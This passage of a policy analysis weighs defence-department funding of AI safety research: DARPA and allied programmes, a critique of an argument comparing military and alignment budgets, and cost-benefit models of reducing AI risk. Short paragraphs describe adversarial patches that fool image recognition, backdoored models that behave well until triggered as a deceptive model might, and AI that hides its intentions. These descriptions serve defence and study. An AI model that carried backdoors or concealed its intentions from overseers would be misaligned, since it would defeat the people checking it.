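The terms favour openness. DARPA accepts only fundamental research, so the department's 2008 promise not to restrict publication should apply. DARPA also expects researchers to release their work under a permissive open-source licence, which would let anyone use and alter it, including a rival company or a foreign army. It told universities that were unwilling to share their intellectual property not to reply. It also asked universities whether they could handle classified research, which may have been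 routine or may mean that DARPA has secret follow-up work in mind.

Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can take part with approval, subject to research security rules. National laboratories cannot take part, which excludes most government scientists. The military academies are the exception. West Point is on the list of institutions, but a project there would fail the test of civilian research even if it published everything.

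By late August, GovSignals showed no active projects or published outcomes for AI Forge. The first cycle had closed by the time of GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but there seems to have been no announcement of winners by late November. AI Forge is therefore evidence that a defence department will offer money for this research on open terms, but it is too early to judge whether the research will be good.

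DARPA plans to revise the programme's challenges every six months, and they have already changed. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* uses a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and lists nine challenges for the second cycle, in four areas instead of three. The new area is AI assurance. One of its two challenges, on checking scientific results that exceed human expertise, continues an interpretability challenge from the first cycle and would interest any university. The other is about how to justify continued trust in a system "for a particular mission", which is much closer to military AI assurance. The word "mission" also appears in the new robustness challenges. Some of this may only be wording chosen for military readers, but a team applying in 2027 could face more specifically military questions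 than one that applied in 2026.

### AICRAFT

AICRAFT is far smaller. DARPA funds it as a "seedling", a trial that may lead to a full programme, under the 6.1 (basic research) code. AE Studio, which runs it, believes alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them. The United States has many more machine-learning engineers than alignment researchers, so AE Studio proposed to lend the researchers some engineers.

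AE Studio invited applications for six places until 27 March 2026. Applicants needed a 500-word abstract and an idea that two weeks of work could support or discredit. The company particularly wanted risky ideas that the researcher's employer or usual funders would not pay for. Each successful applicant would plan the work with a team of engineers, answer their questions during the two-week sprint and watch a demonstration at the end of each week. The researcher would spend about four hours on the project and receive a $1,000 stipend, while the engineers would work at least 60 hours. AE Studio would then recommend promising projects to DARPA for a three-month extension.

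At the advertised minimum, six sprints come to 360 hours of engineering, or about nine weeks' work for one person, so DARPA is not buying much research. AE Studio said it wanted to show that the arrangement works and so build a case for much larger government investment in alignment. It described AICRAFT as the first direct engagement between DARPA and alignment researchers. One commenter objected to its advertising a military project on an AI safety forum.

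There seem to be no published results from the sprints. Even good results would support only part of AE Studio's case. Six successful projects could show that outside engineers can quickly get something useful from an alignment researcher's idea, but without a comparison group the pilot can't establish that the money achieved more than it would have as ordinary grants. AE Studio also chose the projects and has an interest in the programme's growth, so an independent review would be stronger evidence than its own report.

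The call for applications was vague about the terms of publication. It promised each researcher a final report with documented results, but did not specify who would own the code or data. In this kind of research, the code often matters more than the report. If a team found a better way to train a model, others would need the training code to check or use the method.

### CLARA, AIQ and SOLIR

Other current programmes aim to make AI reliable but rarely use the language of alignment. DARPA launched CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) in February 2026. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes it as an attempt to combine two branches of AI. Machine learning, the branch behind chatbots, works on almost any subject but gives weak guarantees. Automated reasoning draws conclusions from explicit rules, so people can check every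 step, but it works poorly on large or untidy problems. DARPA wants researchers to build the two together from the start, rather than attach a reasoning component to a finished language model as companies usually do.

One of the example uses is medical decisions for patients with several conditions. In such a system, a learned component might estimate from a scan how likely a patient is to have a tumour. A reasoning component would hold rules about which drugs are dangerous together, and would prove that the recommended treatment breaks none of them. The proof would be useful to a doctor, but it would cover only the rules. If the learned component misread the scan, the system could prove that the wrong treatment was consistent with every rule.

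Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports that each project can receive up to $2 million for 15 months of work and an optional nine more. Teams that develop the new methods must produce open-source software, while other teams build a library that lets the separate methods work together. DARPA will test this at hackathons and pay teams as they reach agreed milestones. The other suggested uses are managing supply chains and planning courses of action, which armies and companies both do.

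CLARA funds basic and applied research through prototype agreements, which are legally neither ordinary contracts nor grants. A team's freedom to publish papers may therefore depend on the terms of its agreement, whatever happens to the software. CLARA is also a less certain fit for AI safety than AI Forge. If it succeeds, engineers will have a better way to build some new systems, but it may do little for the language models that ministries and everyone else already use.

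DARPA also pays for evaluation. Under its Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme, it awarded the software company Kitware $3.7 million to test AI systems and develop a new way of evaluating them, according to the company's own account, *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The programme combines mathematical theory with experiments to establish when users can rely on a model. Kitware expects the work to help in medicine and manufacturing as well as defence. The problem is plainly a general one, since a test score measures how a model did on one set of questions, and users need to know how far they can trust it on others.

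The defence department also funds universities through its Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), which supports basic research by teams from several institutions. One recent award went to SOLIR, a five-year, $7.5 million project. Rutgers leads the team, which includes researchers from the University of Maryland, MIT, Drexel and the University of Illinois Chicago (Ventsias, 2026, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*).

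SOLIR, like CLARA, tries to combine machine learning with logical rules, but it starts from information theory, the mathematics of how much a receiver learns from a message. The Maryland group will study which concepts and rules an AI system needs for a task, and how far these can be compressed without losing anything the system's reasoning depends on. Compression matters when several machines must share information over a poor connection. The work could apply to rescue robots or military drones, and the group plans to test its software on both emergency response and autonomous systems, and to make it open-source.

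SOLIR's budget averages $1.5 million a year, the same as the cap for a one-year AI Forge project, but its researchers can count on the money for five years. A doctoral student can finish a thesis in that time, and a group can keep working on an idea that fails at first. AI Forge's shorter projects suit a field in which models change every few months, and its managers can drop a poor project sooner. But a year leaves little time for the foundational research that DARPA says it wants, especially when the project leader may spend as little as 20% of their working time on the project.

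### What earlier programmes produced

Three older programmes have run long enough to produce results. From 2017 to 2021, DARPA's explainable AI programme paid universities and companies to build systems that could explain their decisions to users. David Gunning, who started the programme, and colleagues reported in 2021 that users preferred systems that gave explanations. But the explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of understanding them could make performance worse. The programme also produced a public software collection, the Explainable AI Toolkit.

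Some of the defence department's money went to work that now looks like a precursor to causal interpretability. At MIT, David Bau and colleagues studied a network that generated pictures of buildings and found individual units that drew trees. When they switched those units off, the trees disappeared from the pictures. The work had several funders, so the department deserves only part of the credit. Bau's team published the method and researchers with no military connection built on it, which makes it a good example of what the proposal's supporters hope for.

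DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme dealt with inputs that an attacker has designed to fool a model, such as a printed patch that can make an image-recognition system report an object that is not there. GARD's researchers released a set of photographs of such patches and a testing platform called Armory, which lets people compare defences fairly by running the same attacks against each. GARD also paid for improvements to IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of attacks and defences. IBM had begun the toolbox before GARD and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a civilian software organisation, in 2020. Developers can use it to test a bank's fraud detector as readily as a military camera.

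The TrojAI programme funded research on detecting backdoors in AI models. Its money came from IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, so it was not strictly a defence ministry programme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology gave research teams collections of models and asked them to identify those with backdoors. It scored the teams' methods on models they had not seen, and published a leaderboard and much of the data. The tests began with image classifiers and later included language models.

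TrojAI gave researchers a shared way to measure progress in detecting backdoors. This also matters for alignment, because a model with a backdoor behaves well until a particular moment, as a deceptive model might. But before each test, the teams could practise on many labelled models of the same kind. A ministry or hospital checking one large language model has no such collection, so a method that ranked high on the leaderboard might not work there.

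These programmes show that defence and intelligence agencies can fund AI research whose results civilians are free to use. Their effect on safety is harder to judge, because the number of times a free toolbox is downloaded does not show whether it made anyone's system safer. The programmes also do not show that civilian agencies would have left the work undone.

### Outside the United States

Other countries offer fewer examples. In November 2024 the British government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research, with initial funding of £8.22 million. Its partners include the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the AI Security Institute and several universities. The laboratory studies how hostile states might attack AI systems or use them in attacks, so its work overlaps with robustness research. It is a joint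 effort by several departments, and the size of the defence ministry's contribution is unclear.

Germany's Cyberagentur is the closest equivalent to DARPA in this field. The country's defence and interior ministries jointly set it up to pay outside researchers for ambitious work on cyber security. One of its projects, HEGEMON, is a competition to develop better tests for generative AI models in security settings. The tests are mainly meant to help German security agencies choose and check models, but they could also be useful outside government.

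The European Defence Fund pays for AI too, but the European Commission runs it. The fund exists to develop defence technology with companies and institutes from several countries, so its AI projects are mostly military. Australia's defence department put A$50 million over seven years into Trusted Autonomous Systems, a research centre it launched in 2017 with industry and universities. The centre's work on ethics and assurance concerns drones and other autonomous machines more than general-purpose models.

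Japan's defence ministry has funded basic research at universities and companies since 2015 and lets the researchers publish. AI projects are eligible, but the fund is not specifically for AI safety. No public programme like AI Forge appears to exist in Japan or Australia, or at Britain's Ministry of Defence acting alone. Some work may be secret or funded within larger budgets, but secret work would not meet the proposal's terms.

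### The programmes side by side

The last column of the table is a judgement about the research itself. A project can concern AI systems in general even when the ministry chose it for military reasons.

| Programme | Payer | Amount | Recipients | Publication terms | General or military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF | $40 million; first-cycle cap of $1.5 million per project | US universities and military academies | Fundamental research, with permissive open-source licences | Mostly general, with more military wording in the second cycle |
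| AICRAFT | DARPA | Total unclear; $1,000 stipend per researcher, plus engineers | AE Studio and six researchers | Final report for the researcher; ownership of code unclear | General |
| CLARA | DARPA | Up to $2 million per project | Winning research teams | Open-source software required | General, with civilian and military examples |
| AIQ evaluation contract | DARPA | $3.7 million | Kitware | Unclear | General |
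| SOLIR | US defence department, through MURI | $7.5 million over five years | Five universities | Basic research; open-source software planned | General |
| Explainable AI | DARPA | Unclear | Universities and companies | Published papers and a public toolkit | General |
| GARD | DARPA | Unclear | Universities and companies | Public tools and data | General |
| TrojAI | IARPA, an intelligence agency | Unclear | Research teams | Public leaderboard and much of the data | General |
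| Laboratory for AI Security Research | Several UK departments | £8.22 million at first | Government bodies and universities | Unclear | General, with a focus on hostile states |
| HEGEMON | German defence and interior ministries, through the Cyberagentur | Unclear | Competing research teams | Unclear | General models in security settings |
| Trusted Autonomous Systems | Australian defence department | A$50 million over seven years | Companies and universities | Varies by project | Mostly military |

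## The argument from the size of the military budget

Governments spend far more on their armed forces than anyone spends on AI safety, and some campaigners argue that this gap alone is a reason to spend more on safety. Knight Lee makes the case most fully in *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter posted on the forum LessWrong. Lee tells policymakers that if they spend 8,000 times less on AI alignment than on the military, they must also believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller. Almost no expert believes that, so Lee wants policymakers to spend far more on alignment.

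An earlier version, *A better “Statement on AI Risk?”*, was online by late November 2024. Its title refers to the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Lee thought officials could agree with that statement, give a small institute a token budget and feel they had done enough. A comparison with military spending, Lee thought, would be harder to dismiss. The earlier version claimed that a superintelligent AI was "as likely to invade the US (or NATO) as all other countries combined". Lee dropped that claim from the later letter, which relies on arithmetic. Lee admitted having no experience or connections in the field and is the only signatory listed, so readers have only the argument's logic to judge it by.

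### The arithmetic

Lee puts US military spending at about $800 billion a year and AI safety spending at $0.1 billion, a ratio of 8,000 to 1.

Lee assumes that the military threats facing a powerful country are no worse than an 8% chance of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten by 2100. A risk 8,000 times smaller would be 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. In the surveys Lee cites, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe ranges from about 2% among superforecasters to 12% among AI experts.

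Lee then calculates how sure an official must be that all these people are wrong. Suppose the official puts the risk at 0.001% but accepts a probability *p* that further study would persuade them it is really 2%. Their current estimate has to allow for that possibility, so it must be at least *p* × 2%. An estimate of 0.001% therefore requires *p* to be at most 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which means the official must be at least 99.95% certain that further study would not persuade them of the experts' view.

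This reasoning is valid, but it compares one government's spending, $800 billion, with a low estimate of worldwide spending on AI safety, $0.1 billion. Lee also gives a budget of $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, then the best-known federal body in the field. Dividing the $800 billion by that figure would have produced a ratio of 80,000.

### The latest figures

Both numbers in the ratio have grown since. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts military spending in 2025 at $954 billion for the United States and $2,887 billion for the world. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth put the last American defence budget, for 2026, at about $1 trillion (Yeni Şafak, *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*).

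AI safety spending has grown much faster. The grants listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The table repeats Lee's calculation with these totals, keeping the assumed 8% military risk and the 2% estimate for AI.

| Military spending | AI safety spending | Ratio | Implied AI risk | Certainty required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
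| US, Lee's figure: $800 billion | $0.1 billion | 8,000 | 0.001% | 99.95% |
| US, 2025: $954 billion | $0.57 billion | 1,700 | 0.005% | 99.76% |
| US, 2026: about $1 trillion | $1.85 billion | 540 | 0.015% | 99.26% |
| World, 2025: $2,887 billion | $0.57 billion | 5,100 | 0.0016% | 99.92% |

The American ratio has fallen to about a fifteenth of Lee's. An official who accepts the rest of the argument must still be more than 99% certain, which sounds almost as unreasonable as before. But the conclusion now depends more on the estimate of the risk. Suppose the official suspects that forecasters exaggerate tenfold and that study could show a risk of 0.2% at most. On Lee's figures, the official would still have to be 99.5% sure that even 0.2% is too high. On the 2026 figures, 93% would be enough, and many sensible people hold views with that much certainty.

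The 2026 total also overstates spending on technical research in some ways. More than half of it is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, a foundation financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, plans to spend on catastrophic risks of all kinds. The total also includes policy work and training, and Manifund warns that some grants appear twice. But it leaves out government programmes and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

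Nearly all the growth came from private donors, mostly ones who already cared about the subject. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that the big funders, except the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time. A government's own spending is a better measure of what it believes, because foundations' donations are no evidence of that. If the US spent the whole $40 million announced for AI Forge in a single year, and nothing else on AI safety, its military budget would be 25,000 times as large. Other federal programmes would lower that ratio, but probably not to 540.

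Congress could push the ratio up again. President Trump has asked for $1.5 trillion for 2027, about 810 times the 2026 total for AI safety. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion, about 580 times that total.

Any argument for more money based on these ratios assumes that military risk and AI risk are comparable, that budgets should match the size of risks, and that extra money would reduce both risks at similar rates.

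### Comparing wars with AI catastrophes

One commenter on the letter did not understand where its numbers came from. Lee added a footnote in reply, which explains the calculation but gives no evidence for the 8% figure, which does not come from a survey or study. Lee treats 8% as an upper limit. A lower military risk would strengthen the argument, because the AI risk implied by current budgets would then be even lower.

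The harder problem is that the 8% also has to cover harms short of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population. Armies exist to prevent many of these, such as the loss of an ally's territory, a blockade or blackmail by a stronger neighbour. To convert these harms into an equivalent chance of mass death, someone has to decide how many deaths an ally's independence is worth. Lee doesn't attempt this, and two reasonable people's answers could easily differ by a factor of ten.

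The earlier version did address one related objection, that American forces also protect countries far more likely to face invasion. Lee answered that those countries are not 8,000 times less likely to suffer an AI catastrophe either, and that US foreign aid, including aid to Ukraine, came to only about $100 billion a year. The first answer is good, but the second is weak because the United States protects its allies mainly with its own ships, bases and nuclear weapons, which the military budget pays for.

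Still, a factor of ten does not close a several-hundredfold gap. The comparison is crude, but the case against Lee has to rest mostly on the other two assumptions.

### Why budgets should follow marginal effects

The commenter who questioned the letter's numbers also called its opening step a non sequitur, since the right ratio of spending on two causes need not match the ratio of the risks. Suppose a government has $40 million to spend on two dangers. Floods kill 900 people a year, but the country already has good barriers, so each extra $10 million would save only two lives. Gas leaks kill 300 a year, but nobody has yet paid for detectors, so the same money could save more lives there.

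| Extra money | Lives saved if spent on floods | Lives saved if spent on gas leaks |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 2 | 20 |
| Next $10 million | 2 | 8 |
| Next $10 million | 2 | 3 |
| Last $10 million | 2 | 1 |

Floods are three times as deadly as gas leaks, so a budget proportional to total risk would give floods $30 million and gas leaks $10 million, saving 26 lives. A minister who instead considered the marginal effect of money, meaning what each additional $10 million would achieve, would spend $30 million on gas leaks and $10 million on floods, saving 33 lives.

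The example happens to favour the smaller and more neglected danger, as Lee would like. But if gas detectors did not work, the whole $40 million should go to floods, no matter how many people died from leaks.

Lee replied that exceptions need explaining. If a chief executive hires Alice rather than Bob, we assume that the executive thinks Alice is better for the company, although one can invent cases where that is false. Similarly, Lee says, officials who accept that AI is dangerous but spend almost nothing on it should explain why. It is fair to ask for an explanation, but this does not show that none exists.

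Some simple algebra shows what the explanation would have to be. Let *S* be yearly spending on a danger, *R* the risk that remains, and *e* the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. An extra dollar then removes about *e* × *R* ÷ *S* of the risk. If the government has divided its money well, moving a dollar from one danger to the other gains nothing, so this quantity is the same for both. It follows that

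military spending ÷ AI spending = (military risk ÷ AI risk) × (military *e* ÷ AI *e*).

When the two values of *e* are equal, the last term disappears and Lee's rule is exactly right. A footnote to the letter makes this assumption. With Lee's risks of 8% and 2%, the first term on the right is 4. A ratio of 8,000 then makes sense only to someone who thinks that a given percentage increase in spending does 2,000 times as much for military risk as for AI risk. For the 2026 ratio of 540, the figure is 135. This comparison of the effects of spending better describes what a defender of present budgets must believe, because the defender can still agree with the experts about the danger.

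Taken literally, Lee's rule would also require spending about $250 billion a year on AI safety, a quarter of the military budget, because a 2% risk is a quarter of an 8% risk. That is more than the US defence department's entire research and development budget for 2026. Lee doesn't propose a target and claims only that spending is wrong by orders of magnitude.

Another objection is that budgets don't reflect beliefs about risk. One commenter argued that in a democracy, nobody has to think military spending is 8,000 times more useful as long as it is that much easier to agree on, and that it is easier because it preserves the status quo and rewards voters. Lee granted that the letter would probably not persuade politicians who think this way.

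The argument over the 2027 budget supports the commenter's point. *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey, 2026) reports that officials and congressional staff began planning for about $1.1 trillion because Republicans might not have the votes for more. The expected budget fell by about a quarter, though nobody had announced a matching fall in threats. The Senate Appropriations Committee defends its own figure partly on the grounds that it is 3.22% of national income, below the Cold War average. In an older essay, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) complained that the Pentagon had stopped tying its plans to particular threats, and joked that the budget would not fall even if Quakers took over Iran, North Korea and China.

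Lee attributes the gap between military and alignment spending to habit, and all this supports that explanation. But it also weakens the accusation of inconsistency. If votes and precedent set the military budget, nobody can infer from it how large a government thinks military risk is, so it provides no evidence of a belief that the alignment budget contradicts.

### The drone swarm

The liveliest exchange under the letter was about whether money can buy AI safety. One commenter wrote, "Money is useless without something to spend it on." Ministries know how to turn money into military strength, the commenter said, by buying more of what they have and developing better versions, but nobody knows how to turn money into AI safety.

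Lee answered with a thought experiment. A country with a large army discovers that its enemies are building swarms of drones that could cheaply destroy its tanks and aircraft carriers. Its experts cannot agree on a response. Some think the country is doomed. Others suggest lasers, but hear that the enemy will attack in bad weather, when lasers fail. Every defence they test fails. Lee thinks the country should obviously spend a similar amount on its military and explore every possibility, rather than cut the budget because nobody knows what to buy.

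The commenter was not persuaded. If asked to run the defence, they would look for competent people and fund what those people recommended. But no such people exist in the story, so the commenter said Lee was "denying them a solution, while insisting they should spend money on a solution". Lee replied that the first biologists had no idea what modern medicine would look like. The commenter accepted that one should never give up, but said that only concrete plans lead to a budget. Lee agreed and suggested paying AI companies to secure their networks and adopt promising but expensive safety methods, giving grants to universities, teaching the public about the risk, and keeping a reserve to compensate people if a government ever had to shut AI down suddenly. A commenter on the earlier version thought it would be easy to spend a billion dollars on better evaluations and interpretability alone.

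The thought experiment refutes the idea that a problem without a proven solution deserves no money. Armed forces spend heavily on new threats before they have proven ways to counter them. Cheap drones, for example, have unsettled the US military, and its 2027 budget request includes $53.6 billion for drone and counter-drone equipment, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks $1.5 trillion defence budget for 2027*.

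But the imaginary country already has a large military budget, with soldiers, engineers and test ranges it can redirect, and Lee shows that it should not slash that budget. Alignment is a small field, so multiplying its funding, as the letter asks governments to do, works only if enough capable researchers can be found or trained. The country can also test its weapons on a captured drone, whereas alignment researchers have no safe way to test a method on an AI system that is cleverer than they are and might be hiding its intentions.

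Lee also makes a more careful argument, which assumes a 50% chance that alignment spending works about as well as military spending and a 50% chance that it is useless. Its expected effect is then half that of military spending, which might justify an alignment budget half the size of the military budget, but not one hundreds of times smaller. Under the formula, anyone who accepts the 2% risk and defends the 2026 ratio must think there is less than a 1% chance that alignment spending works as Lee supposes, and uncertainty about what to buy does not justify an estimate that low.

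The weakness is that Lee measures "about as well" in percentages, so that 10% more spending cuts either risk by 10%. Yet 10% more for the military costs $80 billion, while 10% more for alignment, at Lee's figure of $0.1 billion, costs $10 million. If that $10 million removed a tenth of a 2% risk, each dollar would do 2,000 times as much as a dollar spent on the military. That could be true, since a neglected field may have many cheap ideas that nobody has tried. But Lee assumes it in a footnote, although it is most of what the letter is meant to prove.

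AI safety funding has since grown about eighteenfold. If each 10% increase had removed a tenth of the remaining danger, more than nine-tenths of the original danger would be gone by now, but no forecast suggests a fall that large. This is a rough check, because AI has become far more capable in the meantime and much of the 2026 funding has yet to produce research.

One commenter feared that the money would do harm because government spending on AI obviously speeds up its development. Lee replied that what matters is the balance between safety work and work on making AI more powerful. Companies were then spending $200 billion or more on making AI more powerful. Another $1 billion for each would multiply alignment funding by five to ten but raise spending on capabilities by half a percent at most. At 2026 levels, the same $1 billion would increase safety funding by only about 54%, still a far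 larger proportional gain than for capabilities. But Lee's reply depends on the two kinds of work staying separate, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it easier to sell.

### The step to the defence budget

Even if Lee is right that governments should spend much more on alignment, it doesn't follow that the military should pay. The letter uses the military budget as a yardstick. A science ministry could fund every item on Lee's list of plans, and several, such as public education and compensation for lost jobs, are neither technical research nor normal work for a defence ministry.

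The comparison does suggest where money might be found. Moving $1 billion from the American military budget to AI safety would cut the military budget by 0.1% and lower the 2026 ratio of military to AI safety spending from 540 to about 350. But the same billion from farm subsidies or a new tax would pay for the same research. Anyone who prefers to take it from the defence budget has to show that the last billion spent on defence achieves less than the last billion spent elsewhere, or that a defence ministry would get more from the money because of something it knows or can do.

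A comparison within the defence budget is more relevant. The administration's 2027 plans included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is more than 1,000 times the sum announced for AI Forge. The gap is striking even without estimates of the probability of war, since both sums concern the same technology and the same department, which has to live with the failures of whatever it installs. Congress may never approve the $46 billion, which belongs to a separate $350 billion bill that had apparently stalled by early December, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. And neither this ratio nor one of 8,000 to 1 shows what another $10 million of research would achieve.

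## What AI safety research is worth, and whether money can buy it

A minister with $1 billion to spend on AI safety research needs to know what a small cut in the risk of catastrophe is worth and how large a cut the money would buy. Economists have established ways to price a small cut in the risk of death, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate how much risk a research grant removes. The best evidence on that question therefore comes from grant programmes and from recent experiments in which AI systems did the research.

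### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the sum governments use to price small reductions in the risk of death. It measures what people will pay for a little more safety, not what any particular person's life is worth. Suppose 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 a year in pay to lower their yearly risk of a fatal accident at work by 1 in 10,000. Together they would give up $10 million a year to prevent an average of one death a year, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

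Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can look at what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for risky work such as servicing nuclear reactors. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, and European agencies mainly on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

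If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than America's yearly GDP per head. This way of valuing safety works best for much smaller risks, because people cannot pay more than they have.

### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones used this approach to ask how much a country should spend on making AI less dangerous. In Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a typical person has an income, spends an amount *x* of it on reducing the risk from AI, and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of a period of *T* years, AI may kill everyone. The probability, δ, falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

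u(*c*) + (1 − δ) × β × *V*

Here u(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β reduces that value slightly because it lies in the future. Spending more on safety means less consumption now but a better chance of living to enjoy the future. At the best level of spending, one more dollar would do equally well either way, which gives

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

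where *s* is the share of income to spend on safety and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The remaining term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, which is the same quantity as *e* in the algebra about Lee's letter.

Jones first tries deliberately low values. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Jones concludes that it could be worth spending at least 1.8% of GDP.

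The full model replaces the fixed η with a curve:

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^*g*]

The starting risk is δ₀, and *g* is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Spending can remove at most a share φ of the risk, and spending one year's GDP removes a fraction ξ of that removable part. In the baseline, the starting risk is 1% and φ and ξ are both one half. Spending one year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending can lower it below 0.5%.

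| Assumptions | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with ten years until the danger | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

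Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values for the main assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs it was at least 1%. But in a third of them it was zero, generally because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), estimates that even 1% would be about $290 billion a year for the United States, nearly 160 times the grants Manifund expected worldwide in 2026.

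A later extension of the model adds modest altruism, estimated from what countries already spend on foreign aid to save strangers. Since safer AI would protect the same strangers, the best level of spending rises from 1.8% to about 4% of GDP. This appeals to people who dislike arguments about distant generations, because it relies only on the concern for others that governments already show.

However, the percentages in Jones's March 2025 paper seem too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American at present incomes. In the baseline, that spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 to each American if a life is valued at $10 million. The mistake appears to be in the units, since the model compares the value of a life with one year's spending, although the spending lasts ten years.

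With all ten years of costs included, the rough formula gives 0.18% of consumption a year instead of 1.8%. That is still about $34 billion, far more than anyone now spends. The correction changes the full model's result more. In the baseline, spending the first year's worth of GDP costs $85,000 a head and lowers risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000, so the best amount to spend is zero. If the starting risk is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the same spending is worth $125,000, well above its cost. The extension starts from the uncorrected 1.8%, so its 4% needs the same correction.

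Using a different method, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if it is as low as the most sceptical AI experts believe. But that figure assumes the risk would be eliminated for certain, which no research programme can achieve.

### The ordinary case for preventing catastrophes

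Shulman and Thornley use a simpler method, the cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to roads and pollution. They want a case for prevention that doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. They argue that a government that followed the strongest form of that view would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and that voters would never accept this.

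They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider three causes: nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Using mostly Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next decade at about 1.85%. They propose a package of precautions, including vaccines, disease monitoring, arms control and AI safety research, that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They think the package would cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

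If a catastrophe killed five billion of the world's nine billion people, a cut of that size would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost upfront and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate the White House tells agencies to use, reduces the benefit to $646 billion, but the package still passes the cost-benefit test.

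These choices are cautious, and the argument counts only American lives. Its weak point is the 0.1-point estimate. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible for the whole package, but most of its money goes to biological threats, where a vaccine or a detector has a fairly clear effect. At most $10 billion over the decade goes to AI safety research and governance.

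A package can pass a cost-benefit test even if one part of it is useless, so the AI part needs its own test. On the same assumptions, $10 billion of AI safety research pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000, which is a low threshold if the research works at all.

### A break-even sum

The same reasoning can show how much research funded by a defence ministry would need to reduce the risk. Suppose the US defence department spent $1 billion a year on civilian AI safety research. At $10 million per life, preventing the certain death of everyone in the country, about 340 million people, would be worth $3,400 trillion. Each year's research would therefore be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of everyone in the country dying by about 3 in 10 million, which is $1 billion divided by $3,400 trillion. If that chance is 1%, the research would need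 to reduce it by about one part in 34,000.

Less favourable assumptions raise the bar, though not by a great deal.

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed, per 10 million |
|---|---|
| Basic sum | 2.9 |
| A life is worth $7 million | 4.2 |
| The benefit comes after ten years, discounted at 7% a year | 5.8 |
| Half the research would have happened anyway | 5.9 |
| All three together | 16.5 |

The calculation also leaves out the benefits to people in other countries and to future generations, and the benefits of preventing smaller disasters in which AI kills thousands or does great economic damage. Counting any of these would make the research easier to justify.

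It also assumes that the research cannot do harm. A change in risk of 3 in 10 million is far too small to measure, whether it is an increase or a decrease. If a project made dangerous systems slightly easier to build, and so raised the risk by that much, it would do $1 billion of damage on top of its cost. A ministry should therefore fund a proposal only if it has some reason to think that the good effects are likelier or larger than the bad ones.

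Passing the test also does not settle how to use a limited budget, because a government cannot pay for every project worth more than it costs.

### Cheaper ways to save lives

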